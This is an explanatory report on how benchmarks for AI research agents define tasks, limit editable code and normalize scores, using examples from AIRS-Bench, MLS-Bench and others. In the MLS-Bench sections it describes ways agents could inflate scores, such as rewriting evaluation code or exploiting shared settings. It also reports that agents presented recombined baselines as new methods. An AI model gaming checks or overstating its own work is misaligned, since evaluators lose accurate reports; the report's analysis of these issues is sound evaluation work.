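# Task specification and comparability in evaluating automated AI research agents

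## What a benchmark for AI research agents consists of

A benchmark for AI research agents is a set of machine-learning problems, with rules for attempting them and a method for scoring the results. An AI research agent is a language model and a scaffold, the program around the model that controls how it searches for, tests and revises solutions. Without step-by-step human direction, the agent reads a description of the problem, writes code, trains one or more models, reads the results, revises the code and submits a result for scoring, usually a file of predictions or code. The benchmark compares the score with a known result on the same problem, often the best human result. Most benchmarks then combine the scores from all problems into one number.

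Governments want these measurements because AI that speeds up AI research could cause capabilities to advance faster than safety work. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in November 2026 that capabilities could advance faster than anyone can measure them or test safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) attaches obligations to a threshold of AI research ability, and in February 2026 the company wrote that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that companies should be required to publicly track AI's progress in improving AI.

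### One task from specification to score

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 20 tasks from Meta and two British universities, includes a small text-classification problem built on the SICK dataset. Each item is a pair of sentences, and a classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The metric is accuracy, the share of pairs it labels correctly.

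The task specification consists of the instructions, data, starting code, rules, budget and grader that define the task. For SICK, the agent receives a written description, training pairs with their labels, test pairs without labels, and the script that will compute its accuracy. It receives no starting code and no information about the best published method or its score.

The task also limits what the agent may use and change. A budget can cap time, computing power, tokens, money or the number of tries, and here it is 24 hours on one H200, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The agent may use pretrained models from the public repository Hugging Face. The editable scope, meaning the files or code regions that an agent may change, is wide here because the agent writes the whole solution. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead allows edits only to the component under study.

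A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. The harness is the software that runs the agent, gives it tools, records what it does, and starts and stops the run. Under the scaffold that Lupidi and colleagues call "greedy", the agent drafts several programs, executes them, repairs the ones that crash and tries to improve the promising ones. A run in MLS-Bench is much shorter. In the main experiments, the agent has 20 actions before it must submit, and at most three of them can be tests of its code. Papers use these terms differently. Lupidi and colleagues list AIDE, a program that searches through candidate solutions to data-science problems, as a harness, while other papers call it a scaffold. Lupidi and colleagues also call repeated runs "seeds", a word that elsewhere means the number that fixes the randomness of a training job. They launched at least ten runs of every task for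 each agent.

When the run ends, the grader turns its output into a raw score. A grader can be code, a rubric or a person; for SICK it is the short script that the agent has already seen. The reference score is a strong result, usually a human one, that marks a fixed point on a task's scale. For SICK it is 90.5%, which researchers published in 2023 after fine-tuning a single language model, RoBERTa. An agent made of the greedy scaffold and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached 93.1%. It fine-tuned two models of this kind and trained a third, very simple one to combine their outputs.

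Many benchmarks also use a baseline, an existing method or starting solution against which they measure improvement. MLRC-Bench, a suite of seven research competitions from 2025, measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the top human participant an agent closes. The best agent tested closed 9.3% of it. AIRS-Bench has no starting solution, so the bottom of its scale for each task is the worst score any agent obtained.

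With a bottom and a reference score, a raw score can become a normalized score, one on a scale meant to be shared by all tasks. In its simplest form the conversion is

normalized score = (agent's score − bottom) / (reference score − bottom).

Suppose the worst run on SICK had scored 50%. The agent's 93.1% would then become (93.1 − 50) / (90.5 − 50), or 1.06, where 1 matches the published human result of 90.5%. Lupidi and colleagues first put the distance from a perfect score on a logarithmic scale. With the same assumed worst score, their method would turn the same 93.1% into 1.19.

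The last step is to combine an agent's results over many tasks into one aggregate score. In AIRS-Bench this is the mean of the normalized scores, with failed runs counted as zero. The agent that beat the human result on SICK averaged 0.40 over the 20 tasks, the highest figure among the 14 agents tested. The 93.1% also overstates typical performance on SICK because it comes from a successful run. The mean normalized score on that task over all agents and all runs was 0.48. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are better evidence of how the measurement works than of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

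### Three comparisons and what each needs

Comparing two agents on one task is the easiest case, because raw scores are enough. Both agents must have the same task specification, including the test data and the grader, and the same tools, budget and number of runs. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ask developers who use *MLE-bench*, a suite of 75 contests from the data-science platform Kaggle, to report the model, the scaffold, internet access, hardware, running time and any contest solutions that they put in the agent's prompt.

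In MLE-bench, GPT-4o did well enough for a Kaggle medal in 8.7% of contests when it used the AIDE scaffold, but in only 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which are both general-purpose scaffolds. This was partly because OpenHands and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until 24 hours had passed or it had produced 500 candidate solutions. Comparing two models therefore requires keeping the scaffold fixed, and vice versa. If both differ, the result is still a fair comparison of two agents, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

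The number of attempts can affect an agent's score as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o had a medal rate of 17.0% when it was credited if any of six attempts earned a medal, about the same as the stronger o1-preview's 16.9% with a single attempt. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power also changes its measured capability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve.

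Comparing one agent's results on two tasks is harder. The agent that scored 93.1% accuracy on SICK also scored a rank correlation of 0.89 on a second task from the same dataset, rating how similar two sentences are. These raw scores are not enough to tell which task it did better. A shared scale helps only if its fixed points mean the same thing on both tasks, and often they do not. The human reference for SICK is a model fine-tuned on the SICK training data, while the reference for another AIRS-Bench task, forecasting demand for shared rides, is a general forecasting model that was not fine-tuned on that task's dataset. An agent beat the forecasting model with a small network trained for the task, so a normalized score of 1 may well be easier to reach on the forecasting task than on SICK.

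Equal budgets do not make tasks comparable either. Lupidi and colleagues gave every task 24 hours and suspect that some would have benefited from more. In *MLAgentBench*, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024) found success rates of 100% on well-established older datasets and as low as 0% on recent Kaggle contests, some of which may have appeared after the model was trained. A gap in success rates between two tasks can therefore reflect what the model has already seen as well as how hard the tasks are.

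Comparing two agents over a whole suite requires meeting the conditions for a single-task comparison on every task. It also requires using the same tasks, normalization, weights and treatment of failures. The treatment of failures is easy to overlook. The leading AIRS-Bench agent submitted a valid solution in 80% of its runs and averaged 0.40 with failures counted as zero. If failures had been dropped instead, its average would have been about 0.50, assuming they were spread evenly across tasks.

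MLS-Bench shows how a mismatch in budget can change a ranking. Lyu and colleagues report two averages for each model, one from its first test and one from its final submission after further attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro on both, by 28.1 to 26.5 on the first test and by 36.0 to 34.9 on the final submission. Comparing Gemini's final score with Claude's first would reverse the order. For ten further models, Lyu and colleagues allowed only one test, so they report only the first-test score.

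### From MLAgentBench to the suites of 2026

*MLAgentBench* appeared on 5 October 2023 with 13 tasks, ranging from improving an image classifier to recent research problems. A workshop presentation followed that December under the title *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*. The benchmark reduced research to a problem that a computer could grade: "given a task description and a dataset, build a high-performing model". The SICK task still has that form. In the version published in 2024, the best agent, built on Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5% of attempts on average.

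Two benchmarks from late 2024 compared agents extensively with people. For MLE-bench, released in October, Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, excluded the community-organized ones, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. The human results came from Kaggle's public leaderboards. In November, the evaluation organization METR released RE-Bench, which has only seven tasks but includes 71 attempts by human experts.

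The 2025 suites moved closer to published research. PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and PostTrainBench tests whether they can improve language models that have finished their initial training. AIRS-Bench and *ResearchGym* (2026) both came out in February 2026. ResearchGym uses five papers, chosen by hand from the 90 left after automated filtering of 1,387 candidates, and divides them into 39 separately graded sub-tasks. MLS-Bench followed in May. The newest, *ARE-bench* (2026), came out in November and draws on researchers' real working sessions and workspaces.

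Other researchers have begun to use these suites in their own experiments. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), for example, bases its experiments on AIRS-Bench and adopts its scoring formula. A benchmark's design choices can therefore affect results in papers on other subjects.

### How widely the suites differ

AIRS-Bench and MLS-Bench each include a table comparing the new suite with earlier ones. The selection below draws mainly on those two tables.

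| Benchmark | First release | Size | Source of tasks | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | October 2023 | 13 tasks | Standard datasets, Kaggle, research problems | Baselines |
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | 75 tasks | Kaggle competitions | Medal thresholds |
| RE-Bench | November 2024 | 7 tasks | Language-model training and coding problems | 71 human attempts |
| PaperBench | 2025 | 20 papers | ICML papers | Rubric |
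| *MLRC-Bench* | 2025 | 7 tasks | Research competitions | Gap between baseline and top human |
| AIRS-Bench | February 2026 | 20 tasks | 17 research papers | Best published result |
| MLS-Bench | May 2026 | 140 tasks | Research questions in 12 areas | Reproduced human methods |

Benchmarks vary even more widely in the table by Lyu and colleagues, which includes one with a single task and another with more than 2,400, and uses 15 different labels for the yardsticks of 20 benchmarks. Tables also differ in how they count the same benchmark. PaperBench is listed as 20 tasks in their table and as 8,316 rubric items in the one by Lupidi and colleagues. PostTrainBench is listed as 28 units in one table and as four models tested on five benchmarks in the other.

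The more tasks a benchmark has, the less any one of them can move the average. Going from 0 to 1 on a single task raises the mean by 0.14 in a suite of seven equally weighted tasks, but by 0.007 in a suite of 140. But more tasks take more compute. Ten 24-hour runs on each of AIRS-Bench's 20 tasks take up to 4,800 hours on an H200 for one agent. Lyu and colleagues put a full pass through MLS-Bench at about 705 hours on an H100, an older Nvidia chip, and offer a 30-task version that needs 99 hours.

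The two tables also differ on what the benchmarks test. Lupidi and colleagues credit both AIRS-Bench and MLE-bench with covering hypothesis generation, while Lyu and colleagues mark both as not testing whether an agent can create a new scientific method. Both judgments are defensible for the SICK result, because the agent had to come up with a plan that beat the published one, but the plan consisted of familiar techniques. Each team also chose the columns of its own table, where its benchmark is the only one with full marks in every column.

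## How tasks are written down

A task specification is usually a folder of files, and the agent sees only some of them. The others prepare the data, compute the score and record where the task came from. Formats differ in how much working code they give the agent and how many rules they leave to the harness. Both affect which problem the agent has to solve, even when the dataset and metric stay the same.

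### The files behind one task

AIRS-Bench defines each task by a research problem, a dataset and a metric. One of its 20 tasks uses SVAMP, a dataset of short arithmetic word problems. In one training example, Philip has 87 oranges in 93 groups and 290 bananas in 2 groups, and the question is how many bananas are in each group (145). The file metadata.yaml holds the task's main fields, several of which the agent never sees.

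| Field | Value for the SVAMP task | Visible to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Research problem | Math question answering | Yes |
| Dataset | SVAMP, default configuration | Yes |
| Metric | Accuracy, where higher is better | Yes |
| Splits | Separate training and test sets | Yes |
| Input column | Story and question joined into one text | Yes |
| Scoring column | Answer | In the training set only |
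| Category | Math | No |
| Reference score | 0.942 | No |
| Source of the reference score | Title, venue, year and link of a 2026 paper | No |
| Note on the reference method | GPT-4 with a prompting template | No |

The agent learns the visible fields from project_description.md, a long prompt in three parts. The first part states the problem in a few sentences. The second lists the dataset's columns and shows one example. The third describes the submission, a file with the header "Answer" and one number for each of the 300 test problems, and includes all of evaluate.py, the script that computes the accuracy. Another script, prepare.py, builds the agent's copy of the data and deletes the answers, equations and problem types from the test set. A separate script builds the grader's copy, which keeps the answers.

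Showing the agent the grading script resolves ambiguities in the word "accuracy". The SVAMP script converts both the prediction and the correct answer to whole numbers before comparing them, so a prediction of 145.9 would count as correct for the bananas problem. But the script can also introduce ambiguities. A comment in the SVAMP script implies that the submission has no header, while the code treats the first row as a header. If an agent followed the comment and submitted 300 predictions, the script would count 299 and the run would fail, however accurate the predictions were.

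Lupidi and colleagues began looking for tasks on the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best published results on machine-learning datasets. They looked for available datasets with separate training and test sets and a best result from between 2020 and 2025. They then wrote each task by hand, confirmed the reference score in the cited paper, checked that the paper used the same metric and split, and replaced the score if they found a better one. This produced about 100 tasks.

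To save computing time, Lupidi and colleagues cut the collection to 20 tasks. They sorted the full collection into four bands of difficulty and searched for a subset on which each agent's average score stayed close to its average on the full collection. In the subset they chose, the two averages differed by 0.004 on average and never by more than 0.02. The match is close partly because they selected the tasks to fit these agents' scores, so it is weaker evidence that the 20 tasks would rank later and stronger agents in the same order as the full collection.

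### Starting from a published repository

*ResearchGym* builds each task from the code repository of a published paper. It represents a task as

I = (R, T, g),

where R is a starter repository, T is a task description and g is a grader. A budget B, which limits running time and the fees for calling language models, can accompany the three. One task comes from a paper on tokenization, the step that splits text into the units a language model reads, for materials science. Here R contains the code that loads the datasets and runs existing methods. T describes the goal, which is to raise F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, on 12 sub-tasks such as recognizing named entities. It also includes a results table with the scores of existing methods and blank cells for the agent's own. The grader computes the scores, and B is 12 hours and $10.

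ResearchGym deleted each paper's own method from its repository. To check that the remaining code still supported a fair test, it restored the method and reproduced the published scores with small deviations. It also used manual checks to verify that the starter code ran and contained no hint of the deleted method.

Unlike AIRS-Bench, this format gives the agent the scores that existing methods reached and lets it call the grader during the run to check its own method. An AIRS-Bench agent has to set aside some of its training data to estimate its score. AIRS-Bench therefore partly measures whether an agent can judge its own work without seeing the test result.

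Lyu and colleagues list seven parts of an MLS-Bench task: a research question, a codebase with marked editable scopes, at least three strong baselines, at least three evaluation settings, a policy on seeds, a rule for normalizing scores and, if the agent may alter the model itself, a limit on the model's size. Several of these are rules for comparing results. AIRS-Bench keeps its equivalents, such as the number of runs and the scoring formula, mostly outside the task files, so another team could use the same files and still get scores that aren't comparable.

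### Separating the problem from the solution

A task specification written in prose and scripts is hard for a program to check. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco et al., 2026) proposes a machine-readable format that builds on Croissant, an existing standard for describing datasets. A task has up to six main properties: input, output, implementation, execution, evaluation and sub-tasks. "Implementation" means the model or code that performs the task, and "execution" covers the computing environment and settings.

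The format has separate file types for a problem and for a solution. A problem file, or TaskProblem, gives concrete values for whatever the benchmark supplies and placeholders for whatever a solver must supply. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, the problem file names the dataset, requires each output to be one of the letters A to D, and lists accuracy as the expected metric. A solution file, or TaskSolution, links back to the problem and fills the placeholders with a particular model, its outputs and its accuracy. A program can then check whether the solution supplies everything the problem requires. For a benchmark of research agents, the format would put the reference result in a separate file, which the harness could withhold from the agent.

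Benjelloun and colleagues tested the format on five benchmark papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They first had an AI agent read each paper and write the corresponding files, and its initial attempt filled in 97.4% of the fields on average. The agent fell short only on CoRe, a benchmark of reasoning about computer code, where it missed three settings that appear within four sentences on page 30 of a 55-page paper. A later attempt captured all three, so the format could represent them.

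They then asked a coding agent to rebuild each evaluation without seeing the original code, using either the Croissant Tasks files alone or the paper alone. Experts judged what share of the metrics the agent had implemented correctly. The average was 97.1% with the files and 90% with the paper. Four of the five benchmarks reached 100% under both conditions, so the whole difference comes from NOVA, a benchmark of brain scans with rare abnormalities. There the agent implemented 12 of 14 metrics correctly from the files and 7 of 14 from the paper. This is promising for long and complicated specifications, but it is based on one benchmark.

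The percentages also reflect human help, because the experimenters allowed up to three guiding prompts for each benchmark. Some of these prompts supplied information that neither the paper nor the files contained. For MedSG-Bench, which tests whether models can locate features in series of medical images, the experimenters took the missing settings from the original evaluation script. For NOVA, they told the agent working from the files exactly how to compute several metrics.

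Such explanations are needed because a problem file lists the expected metrics by name, and the instructions for writing one recommend putting detailed scoring rules in separate documentation. A file can therefore pass every automatic check with "Accuracy" as its only description of the metric, without specifying whether 145.9 counts as 145. AIRS-Bench avoids this ambiguity by including the scoring script. The experiments also covered only evaluations of existing models on fixed datasets. Benjelloun and colleagues expect that training pipelines and multi-stage workflows, which are closer to what research agents do, will be considerably harder to describe.

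### How much code the agent starts with

AIRS-Bench gives agents no starter code, so they have to load the data, choose and train a model, and write a submission in the right format before they can score anything. Only a little over half of all runs produced a valid submission, so a low average score partly reflects difficulty getting any complete program to work. Working starter code would remove much of that difficulty, but also part of what the benchmark measures.

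*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks drawn from 51 papers presented at two leading conferences in 2024. For each task, the agent receives a research question, a high-level description of the method, and the paper's repository without the files that would give the answer away, such as the relevant scripts. The agent must design the experiment, write and run the missing code, and state a conclusion. The hidden solution has matching parts: a list of the experiment's variables and procedures, the necessary code changes, and the paper's answer to the question.

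EXP-Bench automated much of its task creation. A language model extracted the questions and methods from the papers, and an agent searched each repository for the scripts that produced the result. The pipeline ran any scripts the agent found and compared their output with the paper, and people then made a final check. This is how EXP-Bench reached 461 tasks, while ResearchGym, which relied on manual selection and packaging, has five.

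On EXP-Bench, agents scored up to 35% on individual aspects of the work, such as the share of required code components they got right. The best agent, o3-mini with the OpenHands scaffold, produced a correct design, code and conclusion and a program that ran in only 0.5% of tasks. Because the method is part of the input, EXP-Bench measures whether an agent can carry out someone else's plan, not how often it has good ideas. The 0.5% is therefore not comparable to a score from a benchmark in which the agent must find the method itself.

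*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of starting code more directly, by varying how much of it the agent gets while keeping everything else the same. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, is built on four papers whose results other researchers had already replicated. The papers' code contains 85 functions identified as essential to the experiments, and each task replaces the contents of one to five of them with an error message. The agent receives the rest of the code, the text of the paper without its numerical results, and the commands that run the experiments. It must write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produced.

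Pass rates fell steeply when a second function was missing. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the square of the one-function pass rate, which is roughly what to expect if the two functions were independent problems.

| Model | One function removed | Two functions removed | Expected for two independent functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
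| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions removed, most models passed almost no tasks. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benchmark becomes much harder as it approaches replication from scratch. The results support that, but most of the drop is what one would expect from having to solve two problems instead of one. At 36.5% per function, an agent would get five independent functions right only 0.6% of the time. The tests also become stricter, because the average number of experiments whose results must match rises from 6.1 with one function removed to 11.6 with five. The samples are also small. With two functions removed there were 94 tasks, so 9.6% is nine passes and 8.5% is eight. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably start from a much higher pass rate. If so, their pass rates would fall more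 slowly as more functions were removed. Under the same assumption of independence, an agent that got 95% of single functions right would still pass about 77% of tasks with five missing.

Removing more code also changed which skill the task required. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks when it could read the paper and 34.1% when it could not, a difference of one task in 85. Kim and colleagues found that agents could often infer the missing function from the surrounding code. With four functions missing, agents without the paper passed no tasks. A task with one missing function therefore mainly tests whether an agent can complete code from its context, and the paper's description of the method starts to matter only when more code is missing.

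The commands were also valuable starting material because they let agents run their code, read the error messages and try again. Debugging mattered, since 69.4% of first attempts crashed. When GPT-4o had to follow a fixed sequence of steps without this debugging, it passed only 8.3% of tasks with one function missing.

The five benchmarks differ both in the code they supply and in how much they reveal about the method.

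| Benchmark | Code at the start | What the agent knows about the method | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | None | Nothing | A complete solution and its predictions |
| ResearchGym | Repository with baselines but without the paper's method | The baselines and their scores | A new method and its results |
| MLS-Bench | Codebase with full baseline implementations | The strongest methods that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce | A better version of one component |
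| EXP-Bench | Repository without the relevant scripts | An outline | A design, working code and a conclusion |
| AutoExperiment | Repository without one to five functions | The paper's full description | The missing functions and the results |

### Asking for a new method or for a better score

Two agents given identical code can still face different tasks if their instructions describe the goal differently. Lyu and colleagues tested this in MLS-Bench by comparing a prompt for scientific innovation, meaning a new method, with one for engineering optimization, meaning the best result from whatever techniques worked.

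The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed about the same whether the prompt asked for new methods or for engineering. The other models scored higher when it asked for engineering, especially after several rounds of testing and revision. In the main MLS-Bench experiments, the other models are GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, all of which have lower overall averages than Claude and Gemini. A benchmark that asks for new methods will therefore show a wider gap between strong and weak models than one that asks for good results.

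Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that weaker models are better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones. That is plausible, but differences in instruction-following may also contribute. A model that tunes a baseline and presents it as new gets easy gains that a model following the request for a new method literally would miss. Experts who read the submissions found that agents often recombined parts of the baselines and described the result as new. If some models do this more than others, the innovation prompt partly measures how closely each model follows instructions.

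The harness can also introduce differences in wording that are not in the task files. In the experiments by Lupidi and colleagues, AIRA-dojo's prompt describes the agent as a "Kaggle grandmaster" in a competition and asks for a simple first solution that does not combine several models. MLGym's prompt describes it as an autonomous machine-learning researcher and urges it to keep improving its solution after it has one that works. GPT-4o averaged 0.31 with AIRA-dojo's greedy scaffold and 0.18 with MLGym's. The scaffolds' different search methods may well explain most of the gap, but the agents were also following different instructions.

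### What happens when a detail is missing

Gaps in a specification are common enough to affect most attempts to repeat a result. Benjelloun and colleagues cite a 2021 review of language-processing research in which only 14% of reproduced scores exactly matched the originals. The scores often differed because the original conditions were unclear. Their own experiments show how leaving out a single detail can change a score.

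The largest discrepancy involves the definition of a metric that NOVA's paper calls binary F1. The paper reports a score of 5.3%, while the two rebuilt evaluations produced 89.1% and 87.3%, although the experts judged that both had implemented the metric as the paper describes it. The rebuilt versions used a newer Gemini model, which seems unlikely to account for a difference of more than 80 points. Benjelloun and colleagues also mention possible errors in the original script and ambiguity in the paper's description of the evaluation conditions. The agent implemented other metrics incorrectly. Working from the paper, it counted missed abnormalities with an overlap threshold of 0.5 where the text implied 0.3. Under both conditions, it computed the F1 for clinical terms from one pool of words for the whole dataset instead of comparing the words image by image.

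A missing prompt can have a similar effect. AbsenceBench tests whether a model notices what someone has deleted from a text, and one part uses code changes. The paper's prompt directs the model to the lines that changed. The Croissant Tasks version lacked this instruction, so the coding agent wrote a more general prompt. The evaluated model then listed 26 missing lines per example, compared with 13 under the paper's prompt and a correct average of about four. Its F1 score on this part was 23.4%, compared with 44.7% under the paper's prompt. The agent had implemented the metric correctly in both cases, so checking only the scoring code would not have revealed the problem.

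An omission does not always lower the score. CoRe's paper limits each answer to 2,048 tokens, one of three settings that the agent missed when it wrote the files. The evaluation built from the paper applied the limit, and 15 of 489 answers were invalid, probably because the model had used up its tokens on hidden reasoning. The evaluation built from the incomplete files had no such limit and no invalid answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got an F1 score of 94.6% on this version and 80.2% on the one that followed the paper more closely, a gap that a reader who saw only the scores could mistake for a difference between two models.

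The published CoRe score of 92.5% covers 1,584 items of several types, while the two reproductions used only the 489 items of one type. The scores are therefore not directly comparable, although the published one seems to favour the version without the limit. Readers cannot see this difference if a specification or results table omits which part of the data it covers. AIRS-Bench avoids the problem for its test data by naming the split, but its SVAMP description does not fix a validation set, the part of the training data that an agent holds back to compare its own attempts. AIRA-dojo's greedy agents use cross-validation, in which every training example serves for both training and checking, while MLGym's agents divide the data 70 to 30. The agents therefore choose what to submit using different evidence, even though the final test is the same.

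The SVAMP task description also omits the rule on pretrained models. The harness lets agents use them and points to a store of downloaded models, the newest from 2021, but agents may download others. Someone who reused only the task files in a new harness would have to guess the rule. One agent might train a small network from scratch on the SVAMP examples, another might adapt a language model from 2021, and a third might download a recent model that can already do school arithmetic. All three would report their accuracy under the same task name.

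The hidden reference score for SVAMP comes from another version of the problem, in which GPT-4 is prompted without any training on the dataset. The agents' average normalized score on this task was 0.01, the third lowest of the 20. Much of the gap from the reference score may reflect the difference between GPT-4 and the models in the store, and the specification gives the agents no indication that they are being compared with GPT-4.

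## What the agent may change, read and reuse

Benchmarks restrict which code an agent may edit, what it may read during a run and which pretrained models it may build on, and these limits affect how to interpret a gain in score. The SVAMP files omit the rule on pretrained models. In MLAgentBench, by Huang and colleagues, agents may rewrite the entire machine-learning pipeline, including the data processing, model architecture and training process, so a gain in accuracy could come from cleaner data, a larger model, longer training or a new idea. In some MLS-Bench tasks, an agent may edit only one class in one file. These restrictions are meant to rule out every explanation except a new idea, but they also remove many of the choices a researcher would make.

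### An optimizer task in MLS-Bench

Pretraining Optimizer Design, one of the 140 tasks in MLS-Bench, shows how the seven parts of a task fit together. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers it learns, in response to its errors during training. The research question is how the choice of optimizer, the grouping of parameters and the learning-rate schedule affect a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The codebase is nanoGPT, a small public program for training language models, and the editable scope covers the optimizer. The baselines are Lion, Muon and a variant of AdamW, the usual default. The evaluation settings include loss on held-out text, prediction of two other text collections, and accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

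The other three parts are the rules on seeds, normalization and model size. The seed rule requires training with several random seeds if a task's scores vary noticeably from seed to seed. The cap on model size matters less here, because designing an optimizer does not require changing the model.

The agent's prompt marks each file as read-only or gives the range of lines the agent may edit. It also shows each baseline's code for that range and the baseline's results. The agent has four tools, which edit the permitted lines, run a test, undo edits and submit an earlier test result. It can't add settings to the configuration or the training loop, so it has to write any new constants into its own code.

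### Which settings belong to the method

Lyu and colleagues identify three ways to raise a score without inventing a better method: rewriting the evaluation code, exploiting training settings that all methods share, and enlarging the model. They prevent the first by making the evaluation code read-only, and address the second by locking shared settings, such as the batch size and the number of passes through the data, within protected ranges. Settings that help define a method stay editable. In an optimizer task, these include the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the parameter changes are at each stage of training.

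Suppose a baseline trains on one billion tokens in batches of 500,000, so it updates its parameters 2,000 times. An agent that halved the batch size would get 4,000 updates from the same text, and its loss might fall even if its optimizer were no better. Locking the batch size removes that explanation. But also locking the learning-rate schedule to one chosen for AdamW could make a new optimizer look worse than it is, because it might need smaller steps or a slower start.

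Other tasks set different limits on what the agent may edit. One is about adversarial training, which teaches image classifiers to withstand small, deliberate distortions. The agent designs the distortions and the training loss, but the optimizer and learning-rate schedule are read-only. Another is about quantization-aware training, which prepares a language model for storage with only two to four bits per weight. Its editable code includes the learning rate, the number of training steps and the batch size.

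The quantization task therefore seems to depart from the rule that shared settings stay locked. An agent could raise the number of training steps above the default of 500, within the time limit, and improve its score without finding a better way to round the weights. That would be an exception to Lyu and colleagues' claim that their design makes any gain attributable to the component under study.

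### How wide to make the scope

A wide scope gives agents more room for shortcuts, but a narrow one can prevent them from writing a good new method. Lyu and colleagues make the scope just wide enough to implement every established strong method for the problem. They then rebuild each baseline within that scope and revise the setup if any baseline fails to reproduce its published performance.

In the optimizer task, the scope has to allow Muon, which is designed for a network's hidden layers, so the agent must be able to use different optimizers for different groups of parameters.

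The performance check catches baselines that fit the scope but score below their published results, which can happen when the benchmark's software differs from the original. Without this check, an agent could appear to beat a human method when it had only beaten a weakened copy.

Some tasks run at a smaller scale than the original research to save computing time, so the baselines may not reach their published scores. Lyu and colleagues require a scale at which the baselines still rank in their published order. This is a weaker test than matching the scores, because three baselines in random order would match the published ranking a sixth of the time, and the ranking could also be right if all three performed poorly.

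### What happened without the limits

Lyu and colleagues name five models in their main experiments (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) and no others for their tests of the size cap, the editable scope and added reading.

They tested the size cap on four tasks in which the agent can change the model's size. Two are reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a program learns to control a simulated system by trial and error. The other two involve diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In one, the agent has to find a better architecture, and in the other, a better way to specify what kind of image the model should produce.

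Removing the cap did not consistently raise average scores, but some submissions beat the best human method with models that the cap would have ruled out. A claim that an agent has outperformed human researchers can rest on a single submission, so the cap may matter a great deal for that claim while having little effect on the agent's average score.

For the runs without a cap, Lyu and colleagues also replaced the prompt's passage on novelty and size with a shorter one. Under the usual prompt, enlarging the network and tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, do not count as contributions. Some agents may have built larger models partly because the new prompt discouraged it less.

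The cap also does not limit every form of scale. The evaluator counts trainable parameters, so an agent could use more computation without adding parameters by passing the data through the same layers several times. The time limit on each training run restricts this, but submissions can still use different amounts of computation.

In a separate test, Lyu and colleagues let agents edit more of the code, but this did not make the agents more effective. They often made changes unrelated to the task, which introduced errors and lowered their scores. The paper gives no scores or task list for this comparison, so it is hard to judge how large the effect was or whether it applied to the strongest models.

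Two models used the same freedom differently on a task whose normal scope is already wide. The task involves a diffusion model that plans a simulated robot's movements, and the agent may change the network, its guidance signals and the method for choosing among candidate plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro combined two known forms of guidance and got the best score of any agent on the task. GPT-5.4 combined the same two but added several other mechanisms, and the result was less stable than the baseline. A wider scope may therefore favour agents that can judge when to stop adding mechanisms, which is a useful research skill but a different one from inventing a method.

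### Limits that isolate the agent's strategy

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) limits what an agent may edit to find out how much its search strategy matters. The strategy determines which ideas the agent proposes, what it tries next and how it learns from earlier experiments. The benchmark has 18 tasks in 10 areas of machine learning, each built on a recognized baseline in a public codebase. For each task, the agent receives a list of the files it may edit.

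All agents also use the same code editor, which makes one language model call to write each change an agent requests. Agents cannot add their own error-checking loops or document retrieval to the editor. In the main experiments, they share one language model, GPT-5.4. Zou and colleagues can therefore attribute differences in scores to strategy with more confidence than if each agent used its own tools.

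This also makes the agents less like the ones people use. An agent that normally catches errors while editing loses that advantage in FML-bench. If its strategy depends on reliable edits, it may rank lower than it would with its own editor. The results are therefore better evidence about which strategy to build into a new agent than about which complete agent to use.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, with eight tasks, Zou and colleagues instead gave agents the complete repository, suggested which files to modify and protected the code needed for a fair evaluation. Protecting selected code works only if the designers anticipate every shortcut, while a list of editable files requires them to anticipate every useful change.

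Some tasks in that version had further limits. In one, the agent had to improve image classification from only a few examples per class while the network that extracts features from the images stayed frozen. A better feature extractor might have raised accuracy, but the task was about the classification algorithm.

The four benchmarks discussed here differ in how much they let the agent change, and therefore in what a higher score shows.

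| Benchmark | What the agent may change | What a higher score may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | The entire pipeline | Any part of the pipeline |
| AIRS-Bench | The entire solution, including the choice of pretrained model | The method, the pretrained model or both |
| FML-bench | Files on a declared list | The agent's search strategy, if the language model is the same |
| MLS-Bench | Marked lines of code | The component under study |

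### Web search and background reading

An agent with web access might find a published solution and copy it, so Lyu and colleagues switched off web search in their main experiments. They also included the strongest established method they could reproduce among the baselines, so an agent that merely retrieved a known method would be unlikely to beat the best baseline. An agent could still do so by retrieving a stronger method that appeared after the task was written or that the researchers had been unable to reproduce.

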